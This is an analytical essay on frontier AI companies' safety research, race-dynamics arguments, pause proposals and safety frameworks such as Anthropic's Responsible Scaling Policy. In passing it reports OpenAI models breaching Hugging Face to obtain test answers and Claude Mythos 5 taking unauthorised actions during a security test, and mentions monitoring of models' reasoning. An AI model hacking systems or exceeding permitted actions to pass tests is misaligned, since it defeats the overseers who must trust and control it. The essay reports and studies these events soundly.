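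Strauss and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on tests before release, and gave less attention to problems, such as bias, that appear when people use the models. Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for neglected topics in safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorting the papers by research approach.

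These paper counts show which subjects a company chooses to publish on, but they measure effort poorly because a short experiment and a two-year project both count as one paper. Publication rules distort the counts further. Brundage left OpenAI partly over such rules, and DeepMind has held back some papers for commercial reasons. A company could also publish excellent safety research and never use it in the models it sells. Both studies end before the reorganisations of 2026.

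### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can identify some safety staff because researchers sign papers, keep public career profiles and often announce that they are leaving. The loss of a team's leaders therefore soon becomes news. The total number is much harder to establish because each company decides who counts as safety staff. A useful disclosure would answer the institute's survey question by giving the number of full-time technical staff and separating product safety from longer-term research. Four of the five companies that returned the survey declined to give these figures or left no printed answer.

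Compute is the least visible of the measures and probably the most informative about a company's priorities. Everything the public knows about Superalignment's share came from people who talked to journalists. To make a pledge like OpenAI's checkable, a company would have to state the total compute it was dividing, the schedule, and the kinds of work that count, and then let an auditor see the records.

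The authority to delay a release is easier to see on paper than in practice. For example, the institute's reviewers saw that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and they recommended removing that power. The foundation's committee sits outside management and can halt a release, but it depends on staff to warn it of a danger in time. Even people inside the company may struggle to follow the process. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never "really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

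The written rules also don't show how often executives refuse when safety staff ask for a delay. The public heard about the restrictions on Astra because OpenAI announced them, but a refused request normally stays inside the company unless someone leaks it or resigns over it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions that OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and leaks may become rarer as a result.

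## Why the companies say they must move fast

When a safety team asks for a delay, it has to convince executives who have argued for years that moving slowly is dangerous too. Executives have a commercial reason to believe this, but some made the same arguments when there was little money in AI, and an argument can be sound even if it suits the person making it. By 2026, several of these executives were also asking for a way to slow down.

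### Someone less careful would lead

Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, that the world will be safer if the leading developers are careful, and that it is more careful than whoever would take its place. It concludes that it should build frontier models. Anthropic calls this a "calculated bet" in the constitution it publishes for Claude, which describes how the model should behave. Dario Amodei defended the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast.

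Mark Zuckerberg worries less about accidents than about who will control the technology. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he said that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, while Meta would put it in the hands of individuals. He thought the choice between these visions would probably be settled by the end of the decade. That autumn he said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late. Altman and Pachocki (2026) likewise argue in *Built for broad benefit* that the future will be safer if power is widely distributed.

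These companies can't all be the one careful developer, and each new company adds a competitor to the race. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, quoted Anthropic's phrase "calculated bet" and replied that the real risk was the rich and powerful monopolising AI behind closed doors.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a test of Anthropic's sincerity in a post that Willison (2026) republished. The laboratory with the best model could promise not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he thinks a company that does should accept this rule. However, a rival could use the model to build a better one. Progress at the frontier would then stop only if that rival, and each leader after it, made the same promise.

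Anthropic can also reply that several well-funded companies were already racing, so one more made little difference. A simple mathematical model helps show when that is true.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

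A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level, s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

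The cut raises the team's score by ε and therefore its chance of winning by ε/μ. This increase is the same for any number of rivals, because a larger field makes a close finish at the top more likely but makes any one team less likely to be in it. Winning is worth s to the team on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

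The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. Nobody wants to change safety level when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The formula matches the one in the paper.

With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team picks a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team cut its safety level to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise to 59.5%, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25% to 23.8%. Raising the level to 0.6 would also slightly reduce its chance of winning safely. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

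Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. These results come from their formulas with μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Research on AI races found, unexpectedly, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When every team's abilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. AI companies are closer to this second situation than to knowing nothing about anyone's abilities, because they test each other's models as soon as they come out.

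The same assumptions give a rough test of Anthropic's reply. If a third team that insists on total safety joins two teams at s = 1/2, and the original two don't react, the newcomer wins only about 4% of the time and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. If the newcomer instead competes as hard as the others, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A careful entrant therefore does much good only if it is far more capable than its rivals or can change how they behave. Anthropic hopes to change their behavior by setting standards that other companies copy, which it calls a "race to the top".

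The model leaves out that kind of influence. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every pair of teams the same enmity and jumping straight to the equilibrium. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need some safety to be useful at all. The real race also has no single finish line. Companies release models every few months, and a near-disaster can frighten customers, governments and the companies themselves before anyone has won.

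### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models, and others may change as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need such models to prove it. Anthropic concludes that someone has to run an organisation that works on frontier models and puts safety first.

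*When AI builds itself* describes an Anthropic experiment that supports the point about scale. The company asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It then measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so anyone who had tested it only on small models would have been too optimistic.

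OpenAI's chief scientist gives another example in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Progress on reasoning models made it possible to monitor their chain of thought, the written working a model produces before it answers. This monitoring has become one of OpenAI's main ways to spot bad intentions.

Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found *Core views* unpersuasive because Anthropic had said nothing about incentives. He wrote in his published notes that its founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a promise to resist it needed a proper defence. In 2023, Anthropic could point out that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it generally kept its capabilities work private to avoid speeding up the field. By 2026 it was leading the field, and the hacking skills of its Mythos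 model had led the US government to get involved in deciding who could use frontier models.

METR and Redwood Research already do some research on frontier models without working for a company that sells them, but they depend on access that the companies can limit, and they can't retrain a model from halfway through its training to see what changes. Anthropic is probably right that somebody needs to do this research inside a developer.

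However, this argument supports having a frontier model, but not moving the frontier quickly. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic's safety researchers would still be working on one of the best models in the world and would have longer to study it.

### Small steps give society time

OpenAI's main argument is that it should release a series of gradually stronger models so that governments and the public can adapt, instead of building AGI in secret and releasing it all at once. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman published in February 2023, people learn to live with AI by using it, experts' predictions are a poor substitute for that experience, and mistakes do less damage while the models are weak.

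OpenAI later applied this view to its own past. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company claimed it had shown "outsized caution" in 2019 when it temporarily withheld GPT-2, an early language model. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach the company now recommends.

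Small steps help only if people have time to adapt between them. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in July 2026 that at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment every couple of weeks. No legislature and few companies can respond that quickly. Releasing a finished model may be better than hiding it, but that isn't a reason to start training the next one immediately.

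Gradual release also doesn't prepare the public for models that stay inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the public had no chance to adapt to it beforehand.

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing its systems could shift, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It also said that a slower transition from the first AGI to superintelligence would be easier to make safe.

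### A pause would let unused compute build up

In a footnote to the same essay, OpenAI argued that AGI would be safer if it arrived soon but then improved slowly. If development stopped while chip factories kept running, the world would build up a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that nobody was using to train frontier models. When work resumed, developers could use it all at once and make a sudden leap.

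For example, if the largest possible training run grows threefold each year, developers who don't pause take two threefold steps in two years and can study the result of each. After a two-year pause, they could take a single ninefold step. That step would probably be more dangerous than either of the smaller ones, but it would only bring developers to the scale they would have reached without a pause. Researchers would also have had two extra years to study existing models, and regulators could make developers return to full scale gradually.

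In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that Altman was making the problem worse himself. Lovely wrote the post after reports in early 2024 that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip supply. More chips would bring AGI sooner and give it more computing power to improve itself. Lovely later said the post had aged well, because OpenAI secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

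Chips that are busy serving customers today aren't an overhang, as Altman could point out, but a company that developed a much better training method could switch them to it within days. An argument for using existing chips is also a poor reason to order more. Anyone worried about an overhang should want a pause to cover chip production as well as training.

### Delay costs lives

The companies also argue that delay would harm people. If AI will save many lives each year, then each year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* lists drug development, materials science and personalised education among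 the expected benefits.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the race model, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing and disease. Building it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97%.

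This number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years to only 50, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%. The original number also comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, while the companies are mostly choosing when to build it.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence built today would have an 80% chance of going well. By a rough calculation, waiting a year would be worthwhile if safety research raised that chance above about 80.6%, because the better odds would outweigh the deaths in the meantime. If research can progress at least that fast, those deaths are a weak reason to hurry.

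Bostrom's own models also include factors such as how fast safety research progresses and how much people value extra years of life. In many cases he recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment while researchers study the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone some of the benefits. Bostrom made that case in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003. His later argument shows only that selfish people and altruists may want different timetables, not that the 2003 case was wrong.

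### A rival state must not lead

OpenAI warned in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm. Amodei has developed this concern into a strategy, arguing that if China is close behind and its government would use powerful AI for repression or conquest, democracies have to stay ahead and American companies can't slow down much by themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury making a similar argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

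A lead could also allow more caution. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, to extend the American lead so that the country has more time to manage automated AI research. The race model partly supports this. When all abilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. At enmity 1, a team ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same team would choose 0.6, so better relations with China could improve safety as much as doubling the lead.

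For this to work, the leading companies also have to use their lead for safety work, and under commercial pressure they may prefer to keep it. American companies compete with each other too, so a laboratory that is six months ahead of China and six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival will probably act as if it had only six weeks.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, disputes the claim that China would catch up if American companies slowed down. It argues that China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That seems right for companies that learn by copying, but Chinese developers also do original research, so an American slowdown would reduce their gains rather than eliminate them. Amodei would rather restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could allow time for caution without China's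 agreement.

Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure from other AI. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". OpenAI's own models carried out the Hugging Face breach, which supports his warning.

### Calls for a brake

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace would help society get AI right, but would need coordination. When asked, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei said at the same conference that if China couldn't get the chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

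Anthropic and OpenAI set out their positions in June. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Clark says the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

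| Who | What they support | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis, January | A pause | Every other company and country joins |
| Anthropic, June | Slowing down or pausing temporarily | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | Slowing frontier development when needed | An international organisation makes coordinated action possible |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Developing the tools for a slowdown | Government support for an international effort |
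| Pachocki, September | Voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards | No condition about rivals |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed it, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The estimate uses LinkedIn staff numbers, which are far above other counts for OpenAI and DeepMind, so the real shares at those two companies were probably higher. He also found xAI's absence conspicuous.

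The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories also want different things. One OpenAI employee who signed opposed stopping at all, while Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He thought they should have said plainly that AI might destroy civilisation. He also thought security measures would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself.

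The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Experts told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that companies want a neutral body to check that everyone is slowing down, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even though both would prefer to cooperate.

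Checking that every company had paused would be difficult. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company which secretly kept going could take the lead. Negotiators would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Earlier arms-control treaties took decades to prepare, and Anthropic doubts the world has that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". OpenAI was more hopeful in 2023, when it wrote that AGI would need so much compute that the world would know who was building it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector can't tell from outside what its chips are doing.

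Sceptics noticed that Anthropic's call came at a convenient time. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier. A promise to slow down if everyone else verifiably does so also requires no action until there is a way to verify that others have slowed down.

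But each company then paused some work on its own. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitored.

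Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks on unreleased models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

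These pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone, but they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Some politicians don't want to wait for a treaty. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Competition law might prevent this, since governments usually punish rivals who agree to hold back a product. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, mentioned this problem.

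### When would they stop?

*Core views*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system much more capable than people. In that case, Anthropic wrote, nobody should build one, and its own job would be to prove the danger and raise the alarm. It added that it should assume it might be in this scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Taken literally, that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep building. But Anthropic didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient or who would judge it, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

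OpenAI's 2018 charter is more definite about when the company would stop competing. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Typically, this would apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Fewer teams would then be competing, which lowers the risk in most versions of the race model. However, OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, and it has shown no sign of offering to help Anthropic.

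The arguments about careless companies and rival states could justify moving fast almost indefinitely, because someone less careful will nearly always still be building AI. The argument that delay loses lives has a limit, at least in principle, because a company could estimate how much safer another year of research would make its next system and compare that with the lives lost by waiting. Amodei and Hassabis gave no such estimate with their predictions about curing disease.

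Outsiders have made more specific proposals. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause similar work. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In an essay covered by Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040.

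Within the companies, Pachocki has been the most direct. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He gave no date and no test that a company would have to pass. The Rundown AI (2026) asked which laboratories would join a slowdown, what would make them join and who would check that they complied. It also noted that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, so even OpenAI could cite a competitor's release as a reason to carry on.

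## What the companies have promised on safety

Pachocki's call for voluntary slowdowns was too vague for anyone to show that a company had ignored it. The companies' formal promises are more specific. They differ mainly in what would count as a breach and who could do anything about it:

| Kind of promise | What would break it | Who can act on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission statement | Conduct that plainly doesn't serve the mission, which is very hard to prove | An attorney general for a nonprofit, or large enough shareholders for a public benefit corporation |
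| Pledge to a government | Skipping a promised step or missing a deadline | Nobody directly |
| Published safety framework | Ignoring the current text, although changing the text first is not a breach | The company's own board and staff, unless a law requires the framework |
| Duty in law | Failing to do what the law requires | A regulator or attorney general, who can seek fines |

Even voluntary promises have some legal weight in the United States, because regulators can sue a company for deceiving consumers and shareholders can sue it for misleading investors. But a company doesn't deceive anyone by openly withdrawing a promise, and most of the important changes to these promises since 2024 have been open withdrawals.

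A company can claim that almost any strategy serves a mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI has rewritten its mission several times. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the 2024 version was a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and did not mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business. That reading is a little too strong, because the 2018 charter already stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 version and put its safety promises in separate clauses.

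### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival only if it is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would be settled case by case, and the charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years only as an example of a trigger.

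If a rival announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could still keep competing if it doubted the estimate, decided that it was ahead, or concluded that the rival was careless. It would break its promise only if it accepted that every condition applied and kept competing anyway.

In 2023 OpenAI presented its promise to step aside, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It has since abandoned both. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise.

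Altman had written earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, helping one company reach AGI first would be a mistake, however careful that company was. But sharing the technology doesn't address the charter's original worry, because developers are most likely to race when several are close to AGI.

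### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen had done so by the end of that year, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, let outsiders report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to research AI's harms to society and to use AI on problems such as disease.

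These commitments required some outside testing before a company released a major new model, but they set no level of danger that ruled out a release. A company could test a model, find that it was dangerous and release it anyway without breaking them.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, and four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards couldn't bring its risk below the threshold.

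METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and its list doesn't include Mistral or Z.ai, which had both signed. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether it has built an intolerably dangerous model, because each company decides for itself what is intolerable.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

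A framework starts with a risk area, such as biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research. For each area the company sets a threshold, for instance that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. The company also needs a test for whether a model has reached the threshold, and a safeguard to add if it has. Someone must then decide whether the evidence and the safeguard are good enough. The company keeps the right to amend the framework. Of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, all had provisions for updates, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development.

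Thresholds that sound alike can work differently because companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a dangerous model.

Meta, however, based its 2025 thresholds on what its model would "uniquely enable". If another company had already released a model that could do the same things, Meta could presumably argue that its own model enabled nothing new. A careless rival could then lower Meta's standard even without a clause about competitors.

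### Biological weapons under Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the most detailed current text. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed it as the latest version.

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

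The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team with recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. For this threshold, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic doesn't list the tests that decide whether a model has reached either threshold. It stopped relying on fixed tests in 2024 because the most accurate ones kept changing, and now bases its conclusion on all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the announcement of version 3.0 that the evidence on biology is ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the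 time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models. When the evidence is unclear, it adds the safeguards as a precaution.

The safeguards for the lower threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025 and promises to keep them at least as strong.

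For the higher threshold, Anthropic promises to extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, saying that a developer should show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. That would probably require about level 4 security on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation continuously for the lower threshold, but does not say this about the higher one.

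If a new model reaches the higher threshold while Anthropic's security is only at level 3, staff assess the risk. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

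Anthropic could therefore release this model without breaking its policy, as long as it maintained the ASL-3 protections, explained why the benefits justified the risk, and admitted the gap between its security and what it recommends. It would break the policy if it weakened its classifiers below their original standard, or if it relied on the argument about other companies without getting the extra approvals.

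Amodei and the officer can also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

The original policy required ASL-2 safeguards for the models of the time. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI rules, Anthropic would need ASL-3 for models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or do AI research autonomously. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The later versions changed a good deal else besides the pause:

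| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three. Added a threshold for AI research. The ability to spread and survive without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two. Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop |
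| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones. Added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases. Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold. Limited guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

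Not all of these changes weakened the policy. The trust gained real powers in version 3.2, and the risk reports give the public more to examine. Version 3.0 also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judges its own results, and missing one of these goals would not break the policy.

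Some of the changes came when the old rules were about to apply. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied the standard. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced those thresholds. However, it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude, which covered much of what the old rules would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

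Under the current version, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. If compute and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, which is two years' progress at the normal rate.

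METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate is just below this, though METR used a narrower measure and gave a wide range. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test isn't met if AI only keeps overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it also means AI could be doing much of the research without reaching it.

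Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable". Its remaining promises to delay apply only to such models.

### Pausing and competitor conditions

Anthropic described its position in 2024 as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The introduction to version 3.4 now says of its stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations:

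- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will delay as needed to contain the catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their safeguards.

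The most likely situation is between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic has done more than it promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors don't necessarily punish delays.

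The other companies' frameworks also leave room for competition:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Role of competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2023: not to release a model rated above medium risk after safeguards, or keep developing one rated critical | 2025: not to release a model at the "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized"; "Critical" models also need safeguards during development | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
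| Google DeepMind | 2024: to put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready in time | Version 3.0 in 2025 covered manipulation and misalignment; version 3.1 followed | Since 2025, Google has said that its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
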